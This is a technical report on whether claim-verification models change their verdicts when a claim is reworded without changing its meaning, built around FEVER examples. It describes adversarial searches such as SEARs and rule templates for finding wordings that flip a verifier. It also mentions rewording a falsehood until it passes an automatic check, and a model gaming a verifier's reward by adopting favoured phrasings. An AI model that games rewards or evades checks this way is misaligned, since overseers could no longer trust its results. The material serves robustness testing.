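# Sensitivity of claim-verification models to meaning-preserving rewordings of the claim

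## What a claim verifier does and why rewording should not matter

A claim verifier is a model that takes a claim (one sentence whose truth is in question) and some evidence, and outputs a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or leaves it open. Researchers built these models to help with fact-checking, and companies now also use them to catch statements in text written by language models that the source documents do not support. In both uses, the verdict should depend on the claim's meaning and the evidence, not on how the claim is worded. But verifiers often change their verdict when only the wording changes.

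### The FEVER task

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to fool fact-checking systems by changing the claim. Most of those attempts used a dataset called FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification).

The *FEVER* dataset (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), built from Wikipedia, has included reworded claims from the start. Annotators first received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular page and wrote claims about the page's subject, each stating one fact. They then altered these claims in six ways: they rephrased a claim without changing its meaning, negated it, replaced its verb or object with one of the same kind or of a different kind, and made it more specific or more general. For "Barack Obama toured the UK", the guidelines give "President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom" as a rephrasing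 and "Obama has never been to the UK before" as a negation.

In the labelling round, annotators who knew the claim's source page but not its original sentence gave each claim one of three labels. For SUPPORTED and REFUTED, they also had to mark the Wikipedia sentences that justified the label. NOT ENOUGH INFO was for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle. Annotators had to judge from the marked sentences without using their own knowledge, and the instructions favoured caution. A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Evidence about a different person or place refutes a claim only when just one can be correct, as with a place of birth.

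FEVER contains 185,445 claims, with an average length of 9.4 words and punctuation marks. When five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, they reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Thorne and colleagues rechecked 227 examples and found only four wrong labels, so a verifier that disagrees with FEVER is occasionally right.

This report's running example is the FEVER claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". According to Wikipedia, Peter Yates directed *Bullitt*, a 1968 thriller, and D'Antoni produced it, so the correct verdict is REFUTED. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, November 2019) pairs this claim with a reworded one, "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt", which the same evidence refutes. This type of rewording, which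 turns a statement about a named thing into "There is a ... called ...", is an existential restatement. The two sentences may not be strictly equivalent in logic, but they get the same label under FEVER's rules. One could argue that the evidence does not quite refute the claim, since films sometimes have two directors, but then both sentences would be labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO.

### Retrieval and inference

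A FEVER system is given only the claim. It must find evidence in Wikipedia and then infer a verdict from that evidence. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) divides this work into three subtasks: finding documents, finding sentences within them, and verifying the claim.

The baseline system in the original FEVER paper ranks Wikipedia pages by how many words and word pairs they share with the claim, with rarer words counting for more, and keeps the top five. It then uses the same kind of measure to pick the five sentences from those pages that are most similar to the claim. A neural network reads these sentences together with the claim and outputs one of the three labels.

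This last step is a case of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Here the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. Entailment corresponds to SUPPORTED, contradiction to REFUTED, and neither to NOT ENOUGH INFO. In ordinary NLI the premise is given, but a FEVER system has to retrieve it.

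Two scores are in common use. Label accuracy is the share of claims with the right label. The FEVER score is stricter: a claim counts only if the label is right and, for SUPPORTED and REFUTED, the system has also returned at least one complete set of correct evidence sentences. In symbols, let y be the correct label, ŷ the predicted label and Ê the set of sentences the system returned. The claim counts if

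ŷ = y, and either y = NOT ENOUGH INFO or some annotated evidence set E lies wholly inside Ê.

The FEVER score is the share of claims that pass. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, illustrate the rule with the claim "Lily James has been on TV". One annotated evidence set is a single sentence saying that she began her career in a British television series. The other has two sentences, one giving her role in *Downton Abbey* and one saying that *Downton Abbey* is a television drama. A system that answers SUPPORTED and returns only the sentence about her role gets credit for the label but not on the FEVER score, because it has returned neither set in full.

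The gap between the two scores depends on the retrieval. The original baseline had a label accuracy of 50.91% and a FEVER score of 31.87% on the test set, so on about a fifth of all claims it had the right label but the wrong sentences. When Thorne and colleagues gave the same inference model the human-selected sentences, its accuracy on the development set was 80.82%. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) report in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* that 23 teams entered the competition that followed, and that the winner had a label accuracy of 68.21% and a FEVER score of 64.21%. The test set had equal numbers of the three labels, and NOT ENOUGH INFO needs no evidence, so a system that always gave that answer would have scored 33.33% on both measures.

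Retrieval complicates any test with reworded claims. A system uses the claim first to retrieve evidence, and its inference model then judges the claim against that evidence. A rewording can therefore change the verdict by leading the search to different sentences or by changing how the inference model treats the same sentences. To test inference alone, testers supply the same human-selected sentences, known as oracle evidence, for every wording of the claim.

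### The invariance requirement

With e fixed, the requirement on a verifier is short. If c and c' have the same truth conditions, meaning that they are true in exactly the same circumstances, then

V(c, e) = V(c', e) for every evidence e.

The verdicts should match because of what the labels mean. Evidence supports a claim if the claim is true in the circumstances the evidence describes, and refutes it if the claim is false in them. If c and c' are true in the same circumstances, evidence that supports or refutes one must do the same for the other. FEVER's own standard is looser, since it is based on having strong reason to believe a claim, but the same argument applies because a reason to believe c is a reason to believe c'. The words "for every evidence" also cover evidence that neither supports nor refutes the claims. For example, a sentence giving the running time of *Bullitt* doesn't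 show whether either D'Antoni claim is true, so the verdict on both should be NOT ENOUGH INFO.

If a verifier gives different verdicts on a claim c and its rewording c', at least one verdict is wrong. A tester can detect this fault without knowing which one, so the claims don't need labels. This is an example of what software engineers call metamorphic testing. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that the tester checks whether a pair of outputs stands in the right relation, not whether one output is correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a method and tool, inspired by software testing, for writing such tests for language-processing models.

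Accuracy cannot replace a test of this kind, because the same accuracy figures are compatible with very different numbers of changed verdicts. Suppose a verifier is right on 80% of a set of claims and on 80% of their rewordings. If it gives the same wrong answers on the same fifth of the claims both times, rewording never changed a verdict. If it fails on entirely different claims after rewording, the verdict changed on 40% of the pairs.

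A flip is a change of verdict between a claim and its rewording. The opposite fault is a missed change, where the meaning changes in a way that matters but the verdict stays the same. "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" differs from the original claim by one word, and the evidence about Yates now supports it, so a verifier that still returns REFUTED has missed the change. CheckList has a separate test for each fault. As *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarizes them, an invariance test makes changes that preserve the label and checks that the prediction stays the same, while a directional expectation test checks that the label changes in a certain way.

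Testers need both, because a low flip rate on reworded claims is good only if the verifier also detects negations. A verifier that answers REFUTED to everything never flips. A more realistic example is a verifier that gives little weight to small words. It would correctly treat the two D'Antoni sentences alike, but might well miss the "not". Thorne and Vlachos suspect a similar weakness in the systems they tested, most of which lost more accuracy on negated claims than on reworded ones. They attribute this to the systems' reliance on words that the claim and evidence share.

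Detecting a flip requires knowing only that the two claims mean the same, while detecting a missed change requires working out the correct verdict on the altered claim. This is because a rewording should never change the verdict, whatever the evidence, but a change of meaning should change it only for some evidence. If the evidence does not settle whether D'Antoni directed *Bullitt*, NOT ENOUGH INFO is the correct verdict on both the claim that he did and its negation. Likewise, a sentence saying that Obama toured the UK supports both the claim that he did so and the more general claim that he visited a country.

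### Verifiers in current use

There are two main kinds of verifier today. A trained verifier learns the task from labelled pairs of claims and evidence. A prompted verifier is a general language model given the task as an instruction.

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a recent trained verifier. It is a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, tiny by current standards, fine-tuned on 24,100 examples to write a short piece of reasoning and then a label. On LLM-AggreFact, a large benchmark for checking claims against documents, it reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 57.5% for the same model trained to answer without reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a model accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. An attempt to improve the model with reinforcement learning made it worse because, as its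 outputs showed, it often accepted claims that repeated phrases from the document, whether or not the document supported them.

ThinknCheck has only two labels, supported and not supported. Both D'Antoni claims belong under "not supported", as does every claim that the evidence leaves open, so a shift from REFUTED to NOT ENOUGH INFO, which would count as a flip on FEVER, does not change the label. ThinknCheck's output is also partly random, so it can give two different verdicts on the same unchanged claim, and a tester has to separate that randomness from the effect of a rewording.

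One example of a prompted verifier is the single judge used as a baseline in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). A general open-weight model receives a claim, its speaker and date, and a fixed set of passages, and returns one of four verdicts, the fourth being "conflicting evidence". On 300 test claims from fact-checking organisations, a model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186, while a model from the same family three times as large was right on only 156, mainly because it abstained far more often. To see how much a verdict changes when only the order of the evidence changes, Pavlíček and colleagues also gave the smaller model each claim five times with the passages in a different order. The majority verdict was right on 196 claims. Rewording tests similarly measure how much a verdict changes when only the wording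 of the claim changes.

### What an unstable verdict costs

Professional fact-checkers use AI widely, but mostly not to reach verdicts. According to Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025*, 29 organisations in 14 countries used the British charity's AI tools that year. Those tools search for claims and, as Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* describes, raise an alert when someone repeats a claim the charity has already checked. People write all of its fact checks. An unstable verdict does more harm when no person checks it, because anyone who wants to get a falsehood past an automatic check can keep rewording it until they get the verdict they want. Liu and colleagues expect platforms to rely more on such checks, and point to Meta's decision to end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers. That example gives them only limited support, since Meta replaced the partnerships with a scheme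 in which ordinary users contribute.

The other large use is checking whether a language model's output is grounded in its sources. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines this as whether the given context logically supports a statement. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), who work for a company that builds a checker of this type, cite in *GauntletScore* hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models of four leading developers when they summarise a document in front of them. A model may phrase the same fact differently from one draft to the next, and a verifier whose verdict changes with the wording will pass one draft and flag the other. In review work, Hobbs and Hinson write, a wrong flag uses up an expert's time and teaches people to ignore the checker. The opposite error lets an unsupported sentence reach the reader.

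Other measurements also depend on these verdicts. The company Vectara ranks language models by how often they hallucinate, and has used a detection model that scores each summary from 0 to 1, with scores below 0.5 counted as hallucinations. If rewording a faithful summary lowers its score from 0.52 to 0.48, the model that wrote it can drop in the ranking because of its style.

Sensitivity to wording also matters when a verifier is used in training. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a language model that learns to split a claim into subclaims, with a trained verifier, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, supplying the reward. If the verifier scores certain phrasings higher, the model can increase its reward by adopting them. Splitting also makes an error on the whole claim more likely, because the claim counts as supported only if every subclaim does. Suppose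 the evidence supports all ten subclaims of a claim, but each has an independent 5% chance of being labelled unsupported because of its wording. The chance that the whole claim is labelled unsupported is then 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

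## Writing the rewordings

To test whether rewording changes a verifier's verdicts, a tester needs pairs of claims that differ in form but have the same truth conditions. People who write the second claim by hand rarely get the meaning wrong, but Thorne and Vlachos point out that this is expensive and hard to scale. The cheaper methods are rules that apply to many claims at once, automatic searches for wordings on which a particular model fails, synonym substitution, and rewriting by a language model. In general, the more freely a method changes the sentence, the harder it is to tell which edit changed the verdict, and the more outputs someone has to check.

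With any of these methods, it is best to change only the claim. If its meaning stays the same, the dataset's label and evidence sentences still apply, so nobody has to search Wikipedia for new evidence. Thorne and Vlachos left the evidence unchanged for this reason.

### Rules and templates

Thorne and Vlachos suspected that FEVER's annotators had relied on a small set of constructions. They counted pairs of adjacent words in the training claims and found that "is a", "an American", "was born", "directed by" and "starred in" were among the most frequent. A verifier trained on FEVER is therefore trained on many examples of these constructions and far fewer of other ways to state the same facts. Rewording a claim from a common construction into a rare one tests whether the verdict depends on the construction.

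For each common construction, they wrote rules consisting of a pattern and a template. One rule pairs the pattern `(.+) is a (.+)` with the template `There exists a $2 called $1`. Each `(.+)` captures a stretch of text, and the template inserts the first capture at `$1` and the second at `$2`. In the running example, "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", `$1` is "Bullitt" and `$2` is "movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". The output is "There exists a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt", and the label is still REFUTED. The pattern matches only the exact words "is a", so "was a" and "is an" need their own rules.

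Another rule turns "X was directed by Y" into "Y is the director of X". It changes "Bullitt was directed by Phillip D'Antoni", a shorter version of the running example, to "Phillip D'Antoni is the director of Bullitt". The meaning shifts slightly, because "the director" suggests that there was only one, while "was directed by" allows for a co-director. The label still holds under FEVER's looser standard, but the template "Y directed X" would avoid the problem.

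The rule's pattern also needs changing before reuse, because it makes the word "was" optional. The first `(.+)` matches as much text as possible, so `$1` can include "was", and the output then reads "Phillip D'Antoni is the director of Bullitt was". Requiring the verb prevents this.

The March 2019 report by Thorne and Vlachos has 65 rules, of which 23 are entailment-preserving, 19 are simple negations, and 23 are complex negations. The complex negations also change the construction, as in "There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y". Thorne and colleagues' EMNLP paper from that November has 61 rules, with the same number of negations but only 19 entailment-preserving rules. The complex negations help in interpreting errors, because if a verifier handles "X wasn't directed by Y" but fails on the complex version, the negation alone can't explain the failure.

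The main advantage of rules is that each one makes the same change to every claim it matches, so a tester can attribute flips in the model's verdict to that change. A person can also read all the rules in an hour or so. One drawback is that many claims match no rule. In the development set that Thorne and Vlachos used, 2,708 of the 9,999 claims matched a pattern. The rules turned these into 29,495 new claims, about eleven for each original, but the other 73% were left out of the test. A pattern can also match sentences that its author did not foresee, which produces some faulty claims.

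Counting word pairs in FEVER is less useful for testing a prompted verifier. A general language model has been trained on many sentences of the form "There is a film called ...", so a construction that is rare in FEVER may be common in its training data.

### Searching for wordings that flip a model

Someone writing rules by hand has to guess which rewordings a model will fail on. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a method, SEARs, that searches for them instead. It needs only the model's outputs and produces a short list of search-and-replace rules.

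The search starts from sentences on which the model is right. Translation models turn each sentence x into Portuguese and French and back into English, which yields many candidate paraphrases x′. The raw probability of a paraphrase is a poor measure of its quality, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to divide the probability among them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore compare it with the probability of getting the original sentence back:

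S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)).

A paraphrase counts as equivalent if S is above 0.0008, the threshold that best separated the pairs that crowdworkers had judged equivalent from the rest. A paraphrase can therefore pass even if it is about a thousand times less probable than the original sentence. The search keeps the equivalent paraphrases that change the model's output.

It then generalises each of these into candidate rules. Suppose a model that answers questions about images changes its answer when "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?". The smallest rule is "What → Which". Others add the next word ("What color → Which color") or its part of speech ("What NOUN → Which NOUN"). A filter removes any rule if fewer than 90% of its outputs count as equivalent. "What → Which" fails because it also produces "Which is he doing?".

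Many of the remaining rules overlap, so the last automatic step picks a small set R, with at most B rules, that maximises

Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) · F(x, r(x)),

where r(x) is the sentence after applying rule r, and F is 1 if r(x) is equivalent to x and changes the output, and 0 otherwise. Each sentence counts once, through its best rule, so a second rule that flips the same sentences adds little. Finding the best set exactly is intractable. Adding one rule at a time, always the one that raises the total most, is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible total. Finally, a person reads the chosen rules and rejects the bad ones.

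Ribeiro and colleagues compared this with the work of 26 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or language processing. On questions about images, the rules these people wrote flipped 3.0% of the model's correct answers, while the SEARs they accepted flipped 14.2%. Reviewing the SEARs took them about 10 minutes, compared with 17 for writing rules. The SEARs still needed human review, because people accepted on average fewer than 9 of the 20 offered for this task.

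People were better at choosing paraphrases that changed a model's answer than at writing them. For questions about images, crowdworkers found an equivalent rewording that changed the answer in 34% of cases when they wrote their own, and in 45% when they picked from the five best machine-made candidates.

Thorne and colleagues applied SEARs to FEVER, using the predictions of the system that had won the 2018 competition. The number of model queries grows with the square of the number of claims. Generating rules from a sample of 1,000 development claims took about a day, while using all 9,999 took over two months. They also tried rules that Ribeiro and colleagues had found for a film-review classifier. Some of these, such as replacing "movie" with "film", worked well on FEVER claims too.

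SEARs are unlikely to produce anything like the existential restatement. Each rule replaces one continuous piece of text, and the translation models tend to keep the sentence's structure. On the image questions, the automatic paraphrases differed from the originals by 6 characters on average, while human-written ones differed by 18.

The search keeps rewording rules because they caused flips, so the flip rate on them measures how vulnerable a model is to someone deliberately trying to change its verdicts, and will overstate how often ordinary rewording changes them. If the rules come from one model's mistakes, the test is also harder for that model than for the others being compared.

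*Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a more recent search of this kind, for question answering. The search trains a paraphrase generator with feedback from a question-answering model. A failure counts only if the model's answer is wrong and a separate check judges the paraphrase equivalent. The answering model runs without random sampling so that its errors come from the paraphrases, not chance.

### Synonyms and back-translation

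Thorne and colleagues' third method uses WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. The method requires neither access to a model's predictions nor a list of common constructions. Its first step replaces nouns and adjectives in the claim with other members of their sets, so "movie" can become "film" or "picture".

WordNet lists words in their dictionary form, so a word taken from it may have the wrong ending. In the second step, a translation model translates the sentence into another language and back, which usually repairs the grammar. The third step scores each result with the same ratio of probabilities as in SEARs. A low ratio suggests that the meaning has changed, and some sentences with very high ratios were nonsense full of repeated words. Thorne and colleagues therefore ranked all the results by ratio and discarded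 the top and bottom quarters, which left 14,046 new claims from the 9,999 in the test set.

The method takes little work and covers far more claims than the rules do, but its outputs were correct less often than those of the other two methods. It takes synonyms from every sense of a word without checking which sense the claim uses. "Director" shares one of its WordNet sets with "conductor", so a claim about a film's director can become a claim about its conductor. Back-translation can also alter any part of the sentence, so a flip in the verdict may have nothing to do with the synonym. A tester interested in synonyms would do better to replace one word at a time, using a list that a person has checked.

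### Rewriting by a language model

Most testers now have a language model write the rewordings. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations that researchers had used to test language software, such as "moving a 'because' clause should not change the output". They implemented 36, 15 with ordinary code and 21 with a language model. One reason to use a model is the number of rewordings needed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a test with five paraphrases of each of 53,966 benchmark questions, far too many to write by hand. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote them and refused only 31 questions, mostly because of explicit content. Refusals may be more common with political or violent claims, and they are worth counting because they remove a particular kind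 of claim from the test.

The instruction matters a great deal. Cho and colleagues' prompt for general paraphrases asks the model to paraphrase a text and output only the result. Even with examples attached, that is too loose for claim verification, where a small change in meaning can change the correct verdict. Stricter prompts from other fields show what to rule out:

- **Added or missing content.** *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), which tests models on reworded mathematics problems, forbids adding or removing constraints, entities or units. A program then checks that the numbers match the original, and the model tries again if they do not.
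- **Changed names and terms.** The paraphrasing prompt in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) keeps proper nouns, numbers and technical terms exactly as they are. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) likewise fixes the form of the key name in an answer. An unfamiliar alias may well preserve the meaning, but it tests whether the verifier knows the alias.
- **A change in certainty.** The first of those two prompts also requires a qualified statement to remain equally qualified. "Roughly 30%" is true in more circumstances than "30%".
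- **A more general or more specific word.** *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) uses a definition of synonym substitution that allows "general/specific alternation". FEVER treats making a claim more general or more specific as a change of meaning, so a verifier test has to exclude it.
- **Added authority.** In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a model restates claims so that they appeal to an authority or to a consensus. "Experts agree that X" can be false when X is true.

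Two more instructions are worth adding for fact-checking. The rewriter should keep false claims false, because a model that knows who directed *Bullitt* may silently correct the running example. It should also see only the claim. If it sees the evidence, it may borrow words from it, and so make the claim easier to verify. A suitable prompt would be:

> Reword the claim below. Keep every name, number, date and technical term exactly as written. Do not add or remove facts. Do not make the claim more general, more specific, more certain or less certain. If the claim is false, do not correct it. Output only the reworded claim.

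Instructing a model to preserve a claim's meaning reduces errors but does not eliminate them, especially if another part of the prompt conflicts with that instruction. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had a model rewrite claims from scientific papers for five purposes, such as correcting the grammar, sounding more cautious or impressing reviewers. Every prompt ended with an instruction not to alter the factual content, but 26.3% of the cautious rewrites had a hedge such as "approximately" directly before a number or comparison. When asked to impress reviewers, the model changed a statement that a system "excelled in Writing" to say that it "attains peak performance on writing tasks", which is a stronger claim.

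A free rewrite changes several things at once, so if the verdict flips, it is unclear which change mattered. One remedy is to ask for a single type of change. The prompt template in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) contains a definition of one type, a worked example, and an instruction to apply only that type. Wu and colleagues went further in a second experiment by requiring the rewriting model to insert exactly one word from a list and leave every other word in place, which a program can verify.

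Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, also argue for testing logical operations separately, because results on arbitrary paraphrases cannot show which operation causes failures. They built 350 families of questions from templates and checked them by hand, but some of their labels don't match the rewordings. In one family, the "passive" version of "Is it true that cats are mammals?" is "Based on established facts, is the statement 'cats are mammals' accurate?", which is not in the passive voice. A score for a type of rewording means little unless the examples are of that type, so testers should read a sample from each category.

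Every rewriter has its own habits, so a test that uses only one partly measures how the verifier reacts to them. A second rewriter helps separate the effect of those habits from the effect of the rewording itself. Wu and colleagues did this on a small scale with one verifier, Qwen3-VL-8B, which they ran ten times on each claim. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rewrote refuted claims to impress reviewers, the share of "support" answers fell by 2.1 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. When Google's Gemma 4 rewrote them, the share fell by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The two rewriters may not differ, given the uncertainty, but a tester who used only the first would have reported an effect. For cautious rewrites and single inserted words, the two gave similar results.

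The rewriter should also come from a different model family than the verifier. Language models tend to favour their own text and that of related models, which researchers call self-preference bias. A verifier might accept a claim more readily because the wording resembles its own, and the flip rate would then partly reflect the pairing of the two models. Wu and colleagues chose a Qwen verifier for the Gemma rewrites to avoid this bias, though they did not measure how large it would have been. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 as the rewriter and also tested it as one of three verifiers, which makes its results harder to compare with those of the other two. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), on testing forecasts of past events, also specifies a separate model for paraphrasing.

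Researchers should also generate the rewordings once, save them and give the same set to every verifier. Rewriters usually run with some randomness, so if each verifier got a fresh set, differences between the sets would look like differences between the verifiers. To avoid depending on a single prompt, Wu and colleagues wrote five versions of each instruction, assigned one at random to each claim, and kept that assignment for the whole study.

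### Choosing a type of rewording

The table gives an example of each of six common types. The originals are not all true, since a test needs refuted claims too.

| Type | Original claim | Reworded claim | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential restatement | Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni. | There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt. | Construction; nearly all the words stay |
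| Clause reordering | Obama was a senator when he ran for president. | When he ran for president, Obama was a senator. | Order only |
| Active to passive | Peter Yates directed Bullitt. | Bullitt was directed by Peter Yates. | Order and verb form |
| Synonym | Bullitt is a movie. | Bullitt is a film. | One word |
| Double negation | Bullitt is a thriller. | It is not the case that Bullitt is not a thriller. | Two negations that cancel out |
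| Quantifier rewrite | All of the Beatles were born in Liverpool. | None of the Beatles was born outside Liverpool. | "All" becomes "none", with a negated condition |

Existential restatements can test whether a trained verifier depends on the constructions in its training data, once the experimenter has counted how often the new construction occurs there. Comparing synonyms with clause reordering can test whether the verifier matches words between claim and evidence, because a synonym can remove a word they share, while reordering keeps every word. A verifier that changes its verdict for synonyms but not for reordering probably relies on shared words.

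Double negations and quantifier rewrites test how a verifier handles logic. They are easy to generate and in principle exactly equivalent to the original claim, but people seldom write such sentences, so changes of verdict on them are weak evidence of how stable the verifier will be in ordinary use. Quantifier rewrites also apply to few claims. Gu and Chen could use them in only 60 of their 350 families, although the whole benchmark is about logic.

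Types of rewording that look harmless can also change a claim's meaning. "Every critic praised one film" may mean that each critic praised a different film, but the passive "One film was praised by every critic" suggests that they all praised the same one. "He did not resign because he was ill" can mean that he resigned for another reason, but "Because he was ill, he did not resign" can only mean that he stayed. The simplest solution is to leave out claims with two quantifiers or with a negation before "because".

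Free rewriting by two language models is the best of these methods for estimating how often everyday differences in wording will change verdicts, since it produces the kind of variation found in real drafts. A tester who worries that someone will reword a falsehood until it passes should search for failures of the particular verifier, as SEARs do. Published attacks on fact-checking systems can supply ideas for such a search, but many of them change the claim's meaning, and a verifier may be right to change its verdict on those. For example, of the 38 attacks on claims that Liu and colleagues survey, some alter dates and one replaces "Harvard University" with "university".

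## Checking that a rewording keeps the meaning

A changed verdict counts against a verifier only if the reworded claim has the same truth conditions as the original. Some types of rewording change the meaning by construction, and a tester can identify these by writing the sentences in logical notation before generating any rewordings. Other changes in meaning come from errors in generation, which a person or program can find only by checking the outputs.

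### Existential restatements in logical notation

David Cronenberg's film *Crash* came out in 1996, and a different film called *Crash*, by Paul Haggis, came out in 2004. Compare the claim "Crash is a film directed by David Cronenberg" with the restatement "There is a film called Crash directed by David Cronenberg". Let F(x) mean that x is a film, N(x) that x has the title "Crash", and D(x, y) that x directed y. Let d stand for Cronenberg and c for the particular film that the claim is about. The two sentences are then

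original: F(c) ∧ D(d, c)

restatement: ∃x (F(x) ∧ N(x) ∧ D(d, x)).

In the original, "Crash" refers to one particular film, whereas the restatement is true if any film with that title fits. If the claim is about the 1996 film, both sentences are true. If it is about the 2004 film, the original is false, but the restatement is still true because Cronenberg's film exists. Suppose the evidence is a sentence stating that Haggis directed the 2004 film *Crash*. It refutes the original claim about that film, but not the restatement. A verifier that answers REFUTED to the original and NOT ENOUGH INFO to the restatement has therefore given different verdicts, both of them correct.

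Refuting the restatement takes more evidence because it is a claim about every film with the title. The evidence has to establish

∀x ((F(x) ∧ N(x)) → ¬D(d, x)),

which says that Cronenberg directed none of them. Evidence about a single film c is enough only with the extra premise that no other film has that title. FEVER's guidelines, which Thorne and colleagues print in full, apply similar caution to other claims. A list of films that an actor appeared in does not refute the claim that the actor was in some other film, because the list may be incomplete.

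The running example has the same gap. According to the evidence, Peter Yates directed the 1968 film *Bullitt*, but this doesn't rule out another film called *Bullitt*. Since the title is unusual, the evidence still gives strong reason to believe that D'Antoni directed no film called *Bullitt*, which is all FEVER's standard requires. The restatement fails even by this standard when the name is common. "John Smith was born in Leeds" refutes "John Smith was born in London", but "There is a person called John Smith who was born in London" is certainly true.

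FEVER's annotators could resolve ambiguous names because they knew which Wikipedia page a claim came from. Restating a claim in existential form ("There is a...") discards that information. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a team that deliberately exploited ambiguous names by building test claims around names with Wikipedia disambiguation pages.

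The simplest precaution is to leave out refuted claims about things that share a name. Wikipedia marks many of these in the page title, as in "Crash (2004 film)", but a plain title doesn't guarantee that the name is unique, because the best-known thing with that name often has one. Another option is to include an identifying detail, such as the year, in both versions of the claim.

### Weaker and stronger rewordings

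If the film really has that title, the existential restatement is weaker than the original, meaning that it is true whenever the original is true and in some other cases too. Other rewordings are stronger. Whether a rewording is weaker or stronger determines which of the dataset's labels a tester can keep.

| Reworded claim | Examples | Labels that carry over | Labels to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
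| Equivalent | "film" for "movie" | All three | None |
| Weaker | Existential restatement; "only" deleted | SUPPORTED | REFUTED, NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| Stronger | "the director of"; an added detail | REFUTED | SUPPORTED, NOT ENOUGH INFO |

Evidence that shows a claim to be true also shows any weaker claim to be true, so a supported claim remains supported when it is reworded as a weaker, existential claim. Evidence that refutes a claim also refutes any stronger claim.

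The phrase "the director of" makes a claim stronger. On Bertrand Russell's analysis of 1905, "Joel Coen is the director of No Country for Old Men" means that he directed the film and that nobody else did. With j for Joel Coen and n for the film, that is

D(j, n) ∧ ∀y (D(y, n) → y = j).

"No Country for Old Men was directed by Joel Coen" is true, but the reworded claim is false because he directed the film with his brother Ethan. P. F. Strawson argued in 1950 that such a sentence is neither true nor false when nothing fits the description uniquely. On either view, SUPPORTED is no longer clearly the right label. Most films have one director, so a tester who wants to keep this rewording can search the evidence for a second director and drop the claims where one appears.

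Number words can cause the same problem. Under FEVER's guidelines, someone who won five Academy Awards also won three, so "She won three Academy Awards" means at least three. Rewording it as "The number of Academy Awards she won is three" changes the meaning to exactly three.

The guidelines are less strict about tense. Under them, the sentence that Frank Sinatra "was an American singer" supports the claim "Frank Sinatra is a musician". By the same rule, "There exists an astronaut called Neil Armstrong" can keep its SUPPORTED label, even though Armstrong died in 2012. But "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013" counts as false, so a rewording must not add or remove a date.

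### Changes of order

Reordering a claim can change its meaning even though it keeps all the words. In logic, A ∧ B is equivalent to B ∧ A, but people often read "and" as "and then". "Obama became president and won the Nobel Peace Prize" gives the events in the order they happened, in January and October 2009. "Obama won the Nobel Peace Prize and became president" suggests the opposite order, so a verifier could reasonably reject it. Moving a clause that begins with "when" avoids this problem, because "when" fixes the time relation wherever the clause appears.

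Moving a clause can also change what a pronoun refers to. John Lennon was sixteen when he met Paul McCartney, who was fifteen. "John Lennon met Paul McCartney when he was fifteen" is true if "he" means McCartney. In "When he was fifteen, John Lennon met Paul McCartney", most readers will take "he" to mean Lennon, which makes the sentence false.

The template for existential restatements has a similar weakness, because it puts "called" and the name at the end, where they can attach to the wrong noun. "Guy Ritchie is a director once married to a singer" becomes "There exists a director once married to a singer called Guy Ritchie", which reads as if the singer is called Guy Ritchie. Putting the name earlier ("There exists a director called Guy Ritchie who was once married to a singer") solves the problem.

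The earlier example of the critics shows how order can decide which of two quantifiers has wider scope. Let C(x) mean that x is a critic and P(x, y) that x praised y. "Every critic praised one film" is most naturally read as

∀x (C(x) → ∃y (F(y) ∧ P(x, y))),

while the passive, "One film was praised by every critic", suggests

∃y (F(y) ∧ ∀x (C(x) → P(x, y))).

The second formula is stronger, provided there are any critics at all, so by the table above a SUPPORTED label may no longer hold.

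### How often generated claims are correct

For their EMNLP paper, Thorne and colleagues read about 100 claims from each generation method without knowing which method had produced each one. They counted a claim as correct if it was grammatical, had the right label for the original evidence, and met FEVER's requirements.

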